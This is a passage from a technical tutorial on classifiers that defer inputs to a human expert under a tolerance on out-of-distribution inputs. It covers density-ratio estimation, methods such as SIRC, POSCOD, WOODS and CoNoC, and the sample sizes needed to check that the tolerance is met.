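because answering with any label adds g(x) to the OOD acceptance rate and deferring adds nothing. Because of the slip noted earlier, Charusaie and Samadi print [0, …, 0, g(x)] instead, and the published conference version repeats it.

The printed vector reverses the effect of the constraint. Combined with "at most δ", it gives the rule of deferring x when e(x) − k · g(x) > t(x), so the more unfamiliar an input is, the less likely the system is to defer it. With δ = 0.05 in the running example, the system may defer at most 5% of OOD inputs. It defers a third of type B and none of type C, so the OOD acceptance rate is 0.95 when the user asked for 0.05. ID accuracy also falls, to 91.4%, because the expert sees fewer type B inputs.

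Testing two simple policies reveals the error in any implementation, because the constraint function should return 1 for a system that never defers and 0 for one that always defers. A programmer who wants to keep the printed vector can reverse the inequality and require a value of at least 1 − δ.

### Why the best rule may be random

In the running example, no deterministic rule has an OOD acceptance rate of exactly 0.10. Deferring type B inputs leaves the rate at 0.85, and deferring types B and C lowers it to 0.05. To use the whole allowance, the designer sets k to 0.003125, where answering and deferring a type C input are equally good, and lets the classifier answer type C inputs with probability q. Solving 0.05 + 0.80 · q = 0.10 gives q = 0.0625.

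Randomising raises ID accuracy very little here, from 92.850% for the best non-random rule to 92.866%. It can also treat two identical inputs differently, which may be hard to explain to a patient or a customer. A designer can reasonably defer all of type C and accept the small loss.

The computational argument for random rules is stronger. Charusaie and Samadi's hardness result for non-random rules under an expert budget is based on the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. If the expert is always right, deferring an input prevents mistakes in proportion to the input's frequency times the classifier's error rate on it, and uses up budget in proportion to its frequency. Each input is thus an item with a value and a weight, and any knapsack problem can be reproduced by adjusting the frequencies and error rates. An efficient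 method for always finding the best non-random rule would therefore solve every knapsack problem efficiently, which no known method does.

An OOD tolerance creates the same difficulty. The items are the inputs that the classifier might answer, the weight of each is P_out(x), and the capacity is δ. If the designer may split an item, the problem becomes easy, because the classifier can answer inputs in order of value per unit of weight, (t(x) − e(x)) / g(x), and randomise on the one that no longer fits. The random rule therefore ranks inputs by this ratio, which is the quantity in the last column of the table, and applies a cut-off.

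Franc and colleagues find that their optimal rejector also randomises at the boundary, but they point out that when inputs are continuous, boundary inputs usually have probability zero, so a non-random rule is just as good. Randomness matters when a large group of inputs has the same score, as in the running example, where the rejector receives only three types of input.

Even with the correct multiplier, an algorithm can also perform badly if it handles ties poorly. Charusaie and Samadi describe a case in which the expert is always right, two labels are equally likely at every input, and the system may defer at most a share b of inputs. The correct multiplier is 1/2, which makes answering and deferring equally good at every input. An algorithm that breaks ties by answering never uses the expert, so its error rate is 50%. Deferring a random share b of inputs lowers the error rate to (1 −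 b)/2, or 40% if b = 0.2. The algorithm must therefore break ties so that the system defers the full share b.

### The same rule without an expert

If the designer has no estimate of the expert's accuracy, a fixed cost can take its place. Narasimhan and colleagues charge c_in for rejecting an ID input, c_out for answering an OOD input, and 1 − c_in − c_out for a wrong answer to an ID input. They prove that the best rejector rejects x when

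(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − t(x)) + c_out · g(x) > c_in.

Dividing by the first factor gives 1 − t(x) + k · g(x) > c, where k and c are ratios of the three charges. Chow's rule is the special case c_out = 0, where only the classifier's uncertainty counts, and the density-ratio test is the special case c_in + c_out = 1, where only the density ratio counts. The deferral rule can be rearranged into the same form, 1 − t(x) + k · g(x) > 1 − e(x), with the expert's probability of error in place of the constant c.

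Franc and colleagues reach the same sum from their floor on ID acceptance. Their rejector rejects x when

1 − t(x) + w · g(x) > λ, with w = φ · v / (1 − v),

where v is the relative cost of an answered OOD input and φ is the lowest ID acceptance rate allowed. With v = 0.5 and φ = 0.9, the weight w is 0.9. The user's choices fix w in advance, and the designer adjusts the threshold λ until the rejector accepts enough ID inputs. Under Charusaie and Samadi's constraint, the expert's error rate fixes the threshold and the designer adjusts the weight k until the OOD acceptance rate is low enough. The theorem of Franc and colleagues also covers a classifier that makes avoidable mistakes, if the true probability that its label is wrong replaces 1 − t(x).

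Because the two terms are added, a large density ratio leads to rejection however confident the classifier is. Xia and Bouganis's method, SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), instead multiplies 1 minus the maximum softmax probability by a factor that grows as a second score makes the input look more like OOD. If the maximum softmax probability is 1, the product is zero whatever the second score, so SIRC treats the input as the safest possible, even if it is plainly unfamiliar. Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues both conclude that SIRC is not optimal in general. But the sum is guaranteed to be best only when t(x) and g(x) are exact, and designers have to estimate both.

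### Inputs that never occur in the training distribution

The derivation divides by P_in(x), which is impossible if P_in(x) = 0. An average over the training distribution leaves such inputs out altogether, so the OOD acceptance rate needs a second term:

P_out(r = 0) = E_in[ g(x) · (1 − r(x)) ] + P_out(P_in(x) = 0 and r = 0).

If we add a type D to the running example that never occurs among ID inputs but makes up 60% of OOD inputs, types A, B and C account for 2%, 6% and 32% of OOD inputs. A system that answers A and D but defers B and C has a true OOD acceptance rate of 0.62, but a designer who calculates only the first term gets 0.02. The designer can detect the omission by averaging g(x) over ID inputs, which should give 1 but here gives 0.40.

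The best action for type D is to defer, which lowers the OOD acceptance rate without reducing ID accuracy, since no ID inputs are of that type. Narasimhan and colleagues include this as a separate part of their result, which rejects x whenever P_in(x) = 0. The top-label probability t(x) has no meaning at such an input, because the training distribution doesn't determine how likely each label is there. A softmax classifier still outputs a number, so the system should check whether the input is unfamiliar before using that number.

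In the simple case where Charusaie and Samadi take P_out to be the rarest fraction q of ID inputs, g(x) equals 1/q for those inputs and 0 for the rest. The rule then adds k/q in favor of deferring each rare input and decides all the others by accuracy alone. With this P_out, type D has probability zero under both distributions, so its density ratio is 0/0. The rule therefore doesn't determine whether to defer type D, and the designer has to specify that separately.

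### Why low confidence is no substitute

Thresholding the maximum softmax probability is much easier than estimating a density ratio, but the two can disagree completely. Let u be the probability that an input belongs to a new class, given everything visible in it, and let ten known classes share the remaining 1 − u equally. Each known class then has probability (1 − u)/10. Softmax leaves no room for a new class, so the classifier's estimate divides this by 1 − u:

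P_in(y | x) = [ (1 − u)/10 ] / (1 − u) = 0.1.

The top probability is 0.1 whether u is 0.05 or 0.95. No threshold can separate an input that is almost certainly familiar from one that is almost certainly new. The density ratio separates them easily. By Bayes' rule,

g(x) = [ u / (1 − u) ] · [ (1 − π) / π ],

where π is the share of all inputs that belong to the new class. If π is one half, g(x) is 0.053 when u = 0.05 and 19 when u = 0.95, a 361-fold difference.

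Narasimhan and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any confidence threshold, the confidence rule decides wrongly on some distributions. Their proof swaps "accept" and "reject", but the conclusion holds. If the threshold is 0.1 or lower, the rule accepts every input in the example, including those with u = 0.95. If the threshold is higher, the rule rejects every input, including those with u = 0.05.

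Confidence can also rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs receives two images. The first is a cat with probability 0.60, a dog with probability 0.38 and an aeroplane with probability 0.02. Dividing by 0.98, the total for cat and dog, gives a top probability of 0.61. The second is a cat with probability 0.09, a dog with probability 0.01 and an aeroplane with probability 0.90. Dividing by 0.10 gives a top probability of 0.90. A confidence rule with a threshold of 0.8 therefore defers the first image, which almost certainly shows a cat or a dog, and labels the second, a probable aeroplane, as a cat. The division inflates the top probability more when the total probability of the known classes is lower.

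The same reversal can happen without any new class. Narasimhan and colleagues illustrate it with two classes on a line. Suppose the classes are equally common and each follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, one centred at −1 and the other at 1. Inputs near 0 are common, but at 0 the classes are equally likely, so the top probability is only 0.5. At 6 the top probability is 0.999994, even though the density is about 300,000 times lower than at 0. A confidence rule would therefore defer the familiar input at 0 before the unfamiliar one at 6. Deferring the input at 0 may still be right if the expert can tell the classes apart, but it does not help meet the OOD tolerance.

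Other scores from the same classifier can fail for the same reason. Narasimhan and colleagues show that the largest raw score, before the softmax, can be higher on OOD inputs than on ID ones. They add that the margin between the two highest probabilities can also mislead, and that training a classifier specifically to abstain may not help if its best possible rule is still a threshold on confidence. These scores contain no information about P_out, so they detect OOD inputs only when those inputs happen to get lower scores, which the designer can't assume for a new kind of input.

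## Estimating how unfamiliar an input is

The deferral rule needs a value of g(x) for every input, and a designer can't calculate one without knowing or assuming something about P_out. Depending on the data available, a method can use only ID data and an assumption about P_out, add OOD examples that the designer has chosen, or use inputs recorded after deployment.

### Using training data alone

ID data contain no information about which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Franc and colleagues (2024) formalized this observation, building on an earlier result about OOD detection by Fang and colleagues (2022). They call a method successful if, given enough ID examples, it nearly always finds a classifier and rejector with close to the lowest possible risk and close to the required ID acceptance rate. It must do so for every P_in and every P_out. They prove that no method succeeds unless it has only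 one rejector to choose from.

The running example shows why. Suppose the rejector may defer at most 25% of ID inputs, and OOD inputs are either all of type B or all of type C. In either case, a rejector could defer every OOD input and stay within the limit. But the training data look the same in both cases, so the method has to use the same rejector for both, and deferring all of B and C would mean deferring 30% of ID inputs. The best compromise defers five-sixths of each type, which gives an OOD acceptance rate of 17% in either case, however much training data there is.

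The theorem doesn't rule out methods that assume something about P_out. Franc and colleagues call ID-only learning futile only when it makes no assumption about the distributions. A designer who has only ID data should ask what a method assumes and whether that assumption is plausible for the application.

In their simple case, Charusaie and Samadi assume that OOD inputs look like the rarest ID inputs, so the designer needs only a model of the density P_in and a cut-off. If only type C falls below the cut-off in the running example, the estimate of g(x) is 1/0.05 = 20 for type C, against a true value of 16, and 0 for the other types. This estimate is good only because most OOD inputs in the example belong to the rarest ID type.

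An older approach to anomaly detection, which Soen and colleagues relate to deferral, compares P_in with a fixed reference distribution, such as a uniform distribution over all possible inputs. It estimates g(x) as the reference density divided by P_in(x). This ratio is large where training data are scarce and infinite where there are none, so it settles the case of type D, which the first approach leaves undecided. However, Soen and colleagues note that averages over a general reference distribution are difficult to estimate. For images, sampling uniformly from all possible pixel values would produce almost entirely noise, which provides little information about realistic photographs.

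Both approaches depend on how the designer measures inputs. Suppose an ID input is a number x between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that values near 0 are rare. If the designer records x² instead, the density is the same everywhere between 0 and 1, so values near 0 are no longer rare. A true density ratio doesn't have this problem, because the change of scale multiplies P_in and P_out by the same factor.

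### Borrowing a detector's score

The designer can also use the score of an existing OOD detector instead of modelling a density. Xia and Bouganis use two scores calculated from the network's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer. One is the sum of the features' absolute values, which tends to be lower for OOD inputs. The other, the residual, measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which ID features mostly vary. It tends to be higher for OOD inputs, so they use its negative. Neither score uses the softmax, so each can add information that confidence lacks.

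Narasimhan and colleagues put such a score into their optimal rule. Let s_conf(x) be a confidence score, such as the maximum softmax probability, and s_ood(x) a detector score that is higher for familiar inputs. Their black-box rule rejects x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · s_conf(x) − c_out / s_ood(x) < 1 − 2 · c_in − c_out.

This is their earlier rule rearranged, with 1/s_ood(x) in place of g(x). It is optimal if s_ood(x) equals P_in(x) / P_out(x) and the confidence score is exact. If the two scores are only estimates, the rule's loss exceeds the optimum by at most a fixed multiple of their average errors. The error in the detector score is measured after converting that score into a probability that the input is ID.

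Ranking inputs correctly isn't enough for this rule. Suppose a detector gives types A, B and C scores of 9, 8 and 7. The order is right, but the implied density ratios are 0.11, 0.125 and 0.14, while the true ones range from 0.071 to 16. The classifier's advantage over the expert is 0.03 on type A and 0.05 on type C, so as k rises, the rule starts to defer type A at k = 0.27 and type C only at k = 0.35. The most familiar inputs therefore go to the expert before the least familiar ones. Before using a score in the rule, the designer has to convert it to the scale of a density ratio, which takes either OOD examples or another assumption. The score must also be positive, which the negative residual is not.

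SIRC, the method of Xia and Bouganis, avoids that conversion by multiplying. Its first score, S_1, measures confidence and has a highest possible value S_max, which is 1 for the maximum softmax probability. The second, S_2, is a detector score that is lower for OOD inputs. SIRC rejects x when

(S_max − S_1(x)) · (1 + exp(−b · (S_2(x) − a)))

exceeds a threshold. The designer needs only ID data to set a and b. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average of S_2 on ID inputs, and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation. For an input with an average S_2, the second factor is 1.05, so the result depends almost entirely on confidence. Three standard deviations below the average the factor is 2, and six below it is 21.

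An unfamiliar input with a confidence of 0.9 and an S_2 six standard deviations below average therefore gets 0.1 × 21 = 2.1. A familiar input with a confidence of 0.6 gets 0.42, so SIRC rejects the unfamiliar one first. The weakness noted earlier appears before confidence reaches 1. At a confidence of 0.999, the unfamiliar input gets 0.02, which is less than the 0.105 of a familiar input with a confidence of 0.9.

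Xia and Bouganis chose this form because a detector score usually doesn't separate right from wrong answers on ID inputs. If the designer adds a multiple of S_2 to S_1, ordinary variation in S_2 reorders the ID inputs and places some wrong answers above right ones. If the designer multiplies S_1 by S_2 instead, adding a constant to S_2 changes the ranking. SIRC avoids this by measuring S_2 relative to its ID average.

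Their objection to adding the scores applies less to the black-box rule than it may seem, because that rule adds −1/s_ood(x). This term approaches zero as the detector score grows, so the rule also relies on confidence alone for familiar inputs. In tests by Franc and colleagues, the sum generally did better than SIRC with a well-estimated density ratio, but SIRC was sometimes better with an ordinary detector score.

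### Training on chosen outliers

With a set of example outliers, estimating g(x) becomes an ordinary classification problem. The designer trains a binary classifier to distinguish m ID inputs from n outliers. If p(x) is its probability that x is an outlier, Bayes' rule gives

g(x) ≈ (m / n) · p(x) / (1 − p(x)).

The factor m/n removes the effect of the sample sizes. If the samples are equally large, a perfect binary classifier gives type C a probability of 0.941, and 0.941 / 0.059 is about 16. With ten times as many ID inputs as outliers, the probability falls to 0.615. The ratio is then 0.615 / 0.385, or about 1.6, and multiplying it by 10 brings the estimate back to about 16.

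Soen and colleagues use the same conversion in their 2026 method, where the two distributions describe the strengths of the classifier and the expert. They point out that the conversion is unnecessary if a rule only compares the ratio with a threshold, since an equivalent threshold can be applied to the raw score. A system with an OOD tolerance needs the conversion because its deferral rule adds k · g(x) to the expert's accuracy.

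Narasimhan and colleagues train the label classifier and the ratio estimator together. Their decoupled loss is the usual classification loss on ID inputs plus a binary loss for a separate score s(x):

average of log(1 + exp(−s(x))) over ID inputs + average of log(1 + exp(s(x))) over OOD inputs.

The binary loss is lowest when g(x) = exp(−s(x)). If training doesn't reach the minimum, the average error in the estimated probability that an input is ID is at most the square root of half the excess binary loss, taken over an equal mix of ID and OOD inputs. An excess of 0.02 allows an average error of up to 0.1. For very unfamiliar inputs, even a much smaller error has a large effect on the ratio. With equal numbers of ID and OOD samples, an outlier probability of 0.95 corresponds to g(x) = 19, and 0.99 corresponds to g(x) = 99.

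They also propose a coupled loss, which adds a "reject" label to the classifier and includes the penalties for different mistakes in the training objective. A designer who changes those penalties has to retrain the model. With the decoupled version, the designer can train the model once and then try many values of the multiplier.

Outlier exposure, a widely used method, trains on chosen outliers without estimating a separate ratio. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe how it works. The network learns the usual labels on ID inputs, and on outliers it learns to spread its probability evenly over all labels, so that low confidence becomes a sign of an OOD input. If the outlier part of the loss has weight γ and there are L labels, the loss is lowest when the top probability is

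(t(x) + γ · g(x) / L) / (1 + γ · g(x)).

The top probability now falls as g(x) rises, but it still combines ambiguity and unfamiliarity in one number. With ten labels and γ = 1, it is 0.55 both for an input with g(x) = 0 whose top label is right 55% of the time and for an input with g(x) = 1 whose label is certain. No threshold on confidence can separate the two inputs, although only the second adds to the OOD acceptance rate.

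All these methods estimate how likely an input is under the distribution of the chosen outliers, so they rely on future OOD inputs resembling those outliers. Suppose every chosen outlier in the running example is of type B. The system already defers type B because the expert is better at it, so the designer estimates an OOD acceptance rate of zero and leaves k at 0. The true rate is 0.85, because the classifier answers every OOD input of types A and C.

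Good outliers are also hard to collect. Peng and colleagues note that images scraped from the internet often include ID classes, which are laborious to remove by hand. The outliers also usually come from a different dataset, so the network can learn to recognise low-level differences between the two datasets, such as image style, and ignore what the images show. It then does poorly on OOD inputs from a source it hasn't seen.

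Some methods generate outliers instead. VOS, described by Peng and colleagues, models how the features of each ID class are distributed and draws artificial outliers from regions where that class is unlikely. This removes the need to collect images, but it again relies on the assumption that OOD inputs lie in low-density regions, this time among the network's features.

### Using inputs recorded in deployment

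An unlabelled deployment sample contains the OOD inputs that the system really meets, but it also contains many ID inputs. If the designer trains a binary classifier to distinguish this sample from the ID training data, the result is an estimate of P_mix(x) / P_in(x), where P_mix is the distribution of the sample. Let π be the share of the sample that is OOD. Then

P_mix(x) = (1 − π) · P_in(x) + π · P_out(x),

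and solving for the density ratio gives

g(x) = [ P_mix(x) / P_in(x) − (1 − π) ] / π.

Suppose a tenth of the sample in the running example is OOD. The table shows the corrected ratio for each type and the result of using a wrong value of π.

| Type | P_mix / P_in | g with π = 0.10 (correct) | g with π = 0.15 | g with π = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.907 | 0.071 | 0.38 | −0.86 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
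| C | 2.5 | 16 | 11 | 31 |

The order of the types is the same in every column, so a wrong π doesn't affect a rejector that uses only the ranking. But it misleads a designer who uses g(x) to calculate the OOD acceptance rate. If the classifier answers only type A, the true rate is 0.05. With π = 0.15, the designer calculates 0.27 and defers more inputs than necessary. Estimating π slightly too low is more dangerous, because the system can appear to be well within its tolerance when it isn't. With π = 0.095, for example, the calculated rate is 0.016.

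If the ratio is negative, as in the last column, π is too low, but a small error in π may not make the ratio negative. The earlier check, that g(x) should average 1 over ID inputs, can't detect the error because the average is 1 for any value of π the designer uses.

#### Finding the OOD share

Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the share π from a set of certified ID inputs, which could not have come from P_out. For these inputs, P_out(x) = 0, so P_mix(x) / P_in(x) equals 1 − π. The designer trains the binary classifier, averages its estimated ratio over the certified inputs, and subtracts the average from 1 to estimate π. The designer then uses the corrected density ratio in the black-box rule.

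They suggest certifying either prototypical training examples or a random subset of ID data, and they use the random subset in their experiments. A random subset is safe only if ID and OOD inputs never overlap. In the running example, P_mix(x) / P_in(x) averages exactly 1 over all ID inputs, so a random subset would give an estimate of 0 for π, and the correction would divide by zero. Prototypical examples are the better choice. If the designer certifies type A, the estimate of π is 0.093, close to the true 0.1. But g(x) is then zero for type A by construction, so the calculated OOD acceptance rate misses the 5% of OOD inputs that belong to that type.

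No amount of unlabelled data can remove this last error, because the sample in the example has exactly the same distribution as one that is 90.7% ID and 9.3% OOD, with no type A among the OOD inputs. To rule out such ambiguity, Franc and colleagues assume that P_out has no ID component, meaning that it is not a mixture of P_in and some other distribution. They consider this assumption realistic. It holds if at least some kinds of ID input have a density ratio of zero or arbitrarily close to it, but fails if OOD inputs include some of every kind of ID input.

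#### POSCOD

POSCOD, the method of Franc and colleagues, estimates the OOD share and the density ratio in one step, without certified inputs. It builds on the fact that no input is certain to come from the ID training set, because the deployment sample also contains ID inputs. If the two samples are equally large and 90% of the deployment sample is ID, any given input has at most a 1/1.9 ≈ 53% chance of coming from the training set. The sigmoid function that usually turns a binary classifier's score into a probability can exceed this limit and approach 100%.

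Franc and colleagues therefore use a corrected sigmoid. With m ID inputs and n deployment inputs, the estimated probability that x comes from the ID set is

1 / (1 + κ + exp(z(x))),

where z(x) is a weighted sum of the network's features plus a constant. Training finds the weights and κ together. The true value of κ is (n / m) · (1 − π), so the estimated OOD share is 1 − κ · m / n. In the example with equal samples, κ = 0.9 gives π = 0.1.

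The full procedure starts with an ordinary classifier trained on ID data, and POSCOD can reuse the classifier's features. It then fits the corrected sigmoid to the two samples, calculates π and g(x), and adds the weighted ratio to the classifier's estimated probability of error. Finally, it sets the rejector's threshold on ID data. Franc and colleagues prove that the corrected sigmoid is exact if ID and OOD features both follow normal distributions with the same covariance. They don't require this condition in practice, but they advise checking the fit on each dataset. The OOD share in the sample doesn't have to match the share in later use.

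A designer who uses POSCOD with the deferral rule should subtract (1 − π)/π from the density ratio. Franc and colleagues omit this term because it is the same for every input and their adjustable threshold compensates for it, but the deferral rule has no such threshold. Without the subtraction, the ratios in the example become 9.1, 9.6 and 25 instead of 0.071, 0.6 and 16. The range of multipliers that defer type C but not type A shrinks from 0.003–0.42 to 0.002–0.0033, so a small error in k could send every input to the expert. Calculating g(x) as m · exp(z(x)) / (n · π) includes the subtraction and never gives a negative value.

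#### Sorting the sample instead

An unlabelled sample can also supply likely OOD inputs to train on as outliers. Earlier methods clustered similar inputs. If one ID class dominated a cluster, they gave that class's label to every unlabelled input in it, and they treated the remaining unlabelled inputs as OOD. Peng and colleagues argue that a network early in training clusters images badly, so these methods mistake many ID inputs for OOD and vice versa, and training on these errors makes the next round of clustering worse.

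Their 2025 method adds a third group for doubtful cases. It uses the energy score, which in its simplest form is −log Σ_y exp(s_y(x)) and tends to be lower for ID inputs. After a warm-up period, the method sets two thresholds from the scores of the labelled ID data. Unlabelled inputs with clearly low energy join the ID set with the label the network predicts, those with clearly high energy serve as outliers, and the method ignores the rest. It repeats this sorting in each pass through the data and finally retrains the network with the selected inputs.

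Discarding doubtful inputs makes both groups purer, but it also makes the selected outliers less representative of OOD inputs. OOD inputs that resemble ID classes are likely to be discarded or even grouped with the ID inputs. A density ratio estimated from the selected outliers would therefore be too low for these near OOD inputs, for which the tolerance is hardest to meet. The method is better suited to improving a ranking than to calculating an OOD acceptance rate.

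### Avoiding the density ratio

A designer who caps the ID deferral rate doesn't need to estimate g(x) or π at all. Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Training OOD Detectors in Their Natural Habitats*, whose method is known as WOODS. As Narasimhan and colleagues summarise it, WOODS trains a classifier and rejector to

minimise P_out(r = 0), subject to P_in(r = 1) ≤ α and P_in(h(x) ≠ Y, r = 0) ≤ τ.

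The second constraint limits classification errors on accepted ID inputs. P_out isn't available, so WOODS minimises P_mix(r = 0) instead. If the rejector uses its whole ID allowance, then

P_mix(r = 0) = (1 − π) · (1 − α) + π · P_out(r = 0).

The first term is fixed, so minimising acceptance of the recorded inputs also minimises acceptance of OOD inputs. With α = 5% in the running example, deferring type C leaves 87.5% of the deployment sample accepted. Deferring a fifth of type B uses the same ID allowance but leaves 95.2% accepted. WOODS would therefore defer type C, without needing to estimate how many recorded inputs are OOD.

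Narasimhan and colleagues show that the substitution fails when the cap covers all rejections rather than ID deferrals alone, because the ID acceptance rate is then no longer fixed. The user also can't tell from it whether the system meets a tolerance δ. To turn the 87.5% into an OOD acceptance rate of 20%, the designer has to subtract the accepted ID inputs and divide by π, which again has to be estimated.

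#### When ordinary inputs change too

The methods for deployment samples described so far assume that ordinary deployment inputs follow the same distribution as the training data. *Birds of an Odd Feather* (Wald and Saria, 2023) gives an example where this assumption fails. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, a hospital in Michigan found that its tool for predicting sepsis was raising too many alarms, and eventually switched it off. Patients with COVID-19 were absent from the tool's training data, but the mix of other patients had also changed, because at first only people with urgent needs came to the hospital.

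Such a change can badly distort the mixture correction. Suppose that, in the running example, type B grows from 25% to 50% of ordinary inputs while type A shrinks from 70% to 45%. The ratio P_mix / P_in for type B rises from 0.96 to 1.86, and the corrected estimate of g(x) rises from 0.6 to 9.6. Type B now looks highly unfamiliar, although only its frequency has changed.

Wald and Saria propose a method, CoNoC, that flags as many deployment inputs as possible while flagging at most a small share β of the older data. With β = 5%, flagging all of type C covers 12.5% of deployment inputs, while flagging a fifth of type B covers 9.3%, so CoNoC selects type C even though type B has grown. It doesn't use a density ratio or need to know the OOD share.

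CoNoC relies on an assumption that Wald and Saria call the scarcity of unicorns. If a group of inputs was rare in the older data and the detector could single it out, that group must stay fairly rare among ordinary inputs after the change. If type C had grown from 5% to 30% of ordinary inputs, CoNoC would flag every type C input as new. Wald and Saria also prove that some assumption is unavoidable. For any learning method, there are distributions that a perfect detector could separate but on which the method's expected error is at least 50%.

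Under their assumption, the extra error compared with the best available detector comes from how common the rare groups can become, how far β exceeds that detector's false-flag rate, and terms that shrink as the two samples grow. Domain experts have to choose β. If the new category has nothing in common with past data, the ideal detector raises no false flags, but β should still be slightly above zero to allow for sampling error. If β is below the best detector's false-flag rate, CoNoC may miss part of the new category.

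In practice, Wald and Saria reverse the optimisation by minimising false flags on the older data while requiring the network to flag at least a given share of deployment inputs. They do this because training a network to flag as many deployment inputs as possible amounts to labelling them all as new, including the many that aren't, and the network overfits to these wrong labels. They train a network for each of several shares and, on held-out data, choose the one that flags the most deployment inputs with a false-flag rate below β.

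CoNoC produces flags, so its output can't serve as g(x) in the deferral rule. The simplest way to combine CoNoC with learning to defer is to defer every flagged input and apply the ordinary method to the rest. This doesn't weigh an input's unfamiliarity against the classifier's advantage, but it may be the better choice if the mix of ordinary inputs changes so much that any estimated density ratio is unreliable.

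## Setting the threshold and checking that it holds

A designer who has estimates of t(x), e(x) and g(x) still has to choose the multiplier k and check that the system answers at most a fraction δ of OOD inputs. Both steps use finite samples, so k can be too low by chance as well as because of errors in the estimates.

### Fitting the multiplier

The algorithm of Charusaie and Samadi uses a training set and a separate validation set. With the sign of the constraint corrected, it has five steps for an OOD tolerance:

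1. On the training set, fit the class probabilities, the expert's accuracy e(x) and the density ratio g(x). The examples must include the expert's answers as well as the true labels.
2. For a given k, apply the deferral rule to the ID inputs in the validation set. Average g(x) over all of them, counting deferred inputs as zero. The result, C(k), is the estimated OOD acceptance rate.
3. Starting from k = 0, raise k until C(k) is at most δ.
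4. If C(k) jumps from above δ to below it, let the classifier answer a share p of the inputs on which answering and deferring tie.
5. If no k works, report that the tolerance is infeasible.

C(k) never rises as k grows, so a simple search finds the right value of k. If there are several limits, the algorithm has to try combinations of multipliers.

With δ = 0.10 in the running example, p is 0.0625, the share of type C inputs left with the classifier in the earlier calculation. The main text of the paper mistakenly attaches p to deferral, which would give an OOD acceptance rate of 0.80 here, but the proof in the appendix is correct on this point.

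If the OOD tolerance is the only limit, step 5 never applies, because a large enough k defers every input with a positive estimate of g(x), and the remaining inputs add nothing to C(k). This can hide a failure. In the earlier estimate based on the rarest ID inputs, g(x) is 20 for type C and zero for the other types, so C(k) falls to zero even though no k makes the system defer type A. A count on real OOD examples would show that the classifier still answers about 5% of them, so a tolerance of 0.01 is infeasible with this estimate.

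### What the algorithm guarantees

Charusaie and Samadi prove that if C(k) is at most δ on n validation inputs, then with probability at least 1 − η the true rate exceeds δ by no more than an error of order

(√(log n) + √(log(1/η))) / √n,

plus the error in the estimated scores. To be safe, the designer should therefore aim for δ minus both errors.

The first error shrinks slowly as the validation set grows, and its constants are large. One term in the appendix is 12d · √(ln(12d/η) / n), where d is the number of possible actions and n is the number of validation inputs. A classifier with two labels has three actions, counting deferral, so at 95% confidence this term alone falls to 0.05 only with about 3.4 million validation inputs. The theorem shows that the method works with enough data, but it doesn't guarantee a tolerance of 0.05 with a validation set of ordinary size.

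The proof also assumes the constraint function is at most 1. An expert budget satisfies this because its function is always 0 or 1. For an OOD tolerance, the function is g(x), which averages 1 over ID inputs if every kind of OOD input also occurs among the ID inputs. In that case, g(x) exceeds 1 somewhere unless P_out and P_in are the same. If g(x) has a maximum G, the designer can divide the constraint by G, but the error bound grows by a factor of G and the required sample size by a factor of G². In the running example, G is 16, so the required sample is 256 times as large. If g(x) has no upper limit, the theorem gives no bound.

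The deferral rule removes part of this problem by deferring every input with an estimated ratio above 1/k. If the designer starts the search at some small positive k, the averages include only bounded numbers. But this limits only the sampling error, because the true ratio can be far above the estimate. The theorem uses the error in the scores at the worst input, where even a good estimate of g(x) can be off by more than 1. An error that large makes the safe target negative. The paper's experiments cover only fairness constraints, so they don't show how large these errors are for OOD inputs.

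### Reweighting ID inputs or counting OOD ones

Step 2 uses importance sampling to estimate the OOD acceptance rate from reweighted ID inputs, without using any OOD inputs. The alternative is to collect OOD inputs, run the system on them and count how many the classifier answers.

If g(x) is exact and never very large, reweighting is more precise than counting. Suppose the classifier answers only type A in the running example, so the true rate is 5%. The reweighted estimate from 1,000 ID inputs has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for counting on 1,000 OOD inputs.

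The advantage disappears when OOD inputs are very different from ID ones. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting, accurate reweighting takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log g(x) over OOD inputs. In the running example, D is 2.0 and exp(D) is about 7. But if an input consists of 40 independent, normally distributed features, each averaging one standard deviation higher in OOD inputs, D is 20 and reweighting takes about 485 million ID inputs.

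Too small a validation set usually makes the estimate too low, which is more dangerous than an estimate that is too high. Suppose half of all OOD inputs are of a kind that makes up one in 10,000 ID inputs. A validation set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate then leaves out half of the OOD inputs. The earlier check reveals this gap, because the average of g(x) is about 0.5 instead of 1.

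The estimate can be even worse at k = 0, where the rule doesn't limit g(x). *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that reweighting can have an infinite mean squared error if the squared ratio has an infinite average over ID inputs. According to *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), this can happen even when D is finite. The critical sample size is then still exp(D), but part of the error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data.

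*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes a standard remedy, capping the weights. This makes the estimate less variable but also lowers it. With a cap of 10 in the running example, a system that answers types A and C appears to have an OOD acceptance rate of 0.55, when the true rate is 0.85. Capped weights are therefore a poor basis for claiming that a system meets its tolerance.

Counting doesn't require g(x) or any assumption about its size, so errors in the estimated ratio can't affect the result. The difficulty is finding suitable examples.

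### How many OOD examples a check needs

If the true OOD acceptance rate is 5%, the chance that the classifier answers none of n independent OOD examples is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. So if it answers none of 59, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 5%. For a limit of 1%, it must answer none of 299. The table also gives the test sizes needed if a few answers are allowed.

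| Answered OOD examples allowed | Examples needed for a 5% limit | Examples needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The smallest test often rejects good systems. A classifier that answers 1% of OOD inputs has only a 55% chance of answering none of the 59 examples, as the test requires. If the test uses 153 examples and allows up to three answers, the same classifier passes 93% of the time. The designer must choose the row before looking at the results, because repeating the test until the system passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

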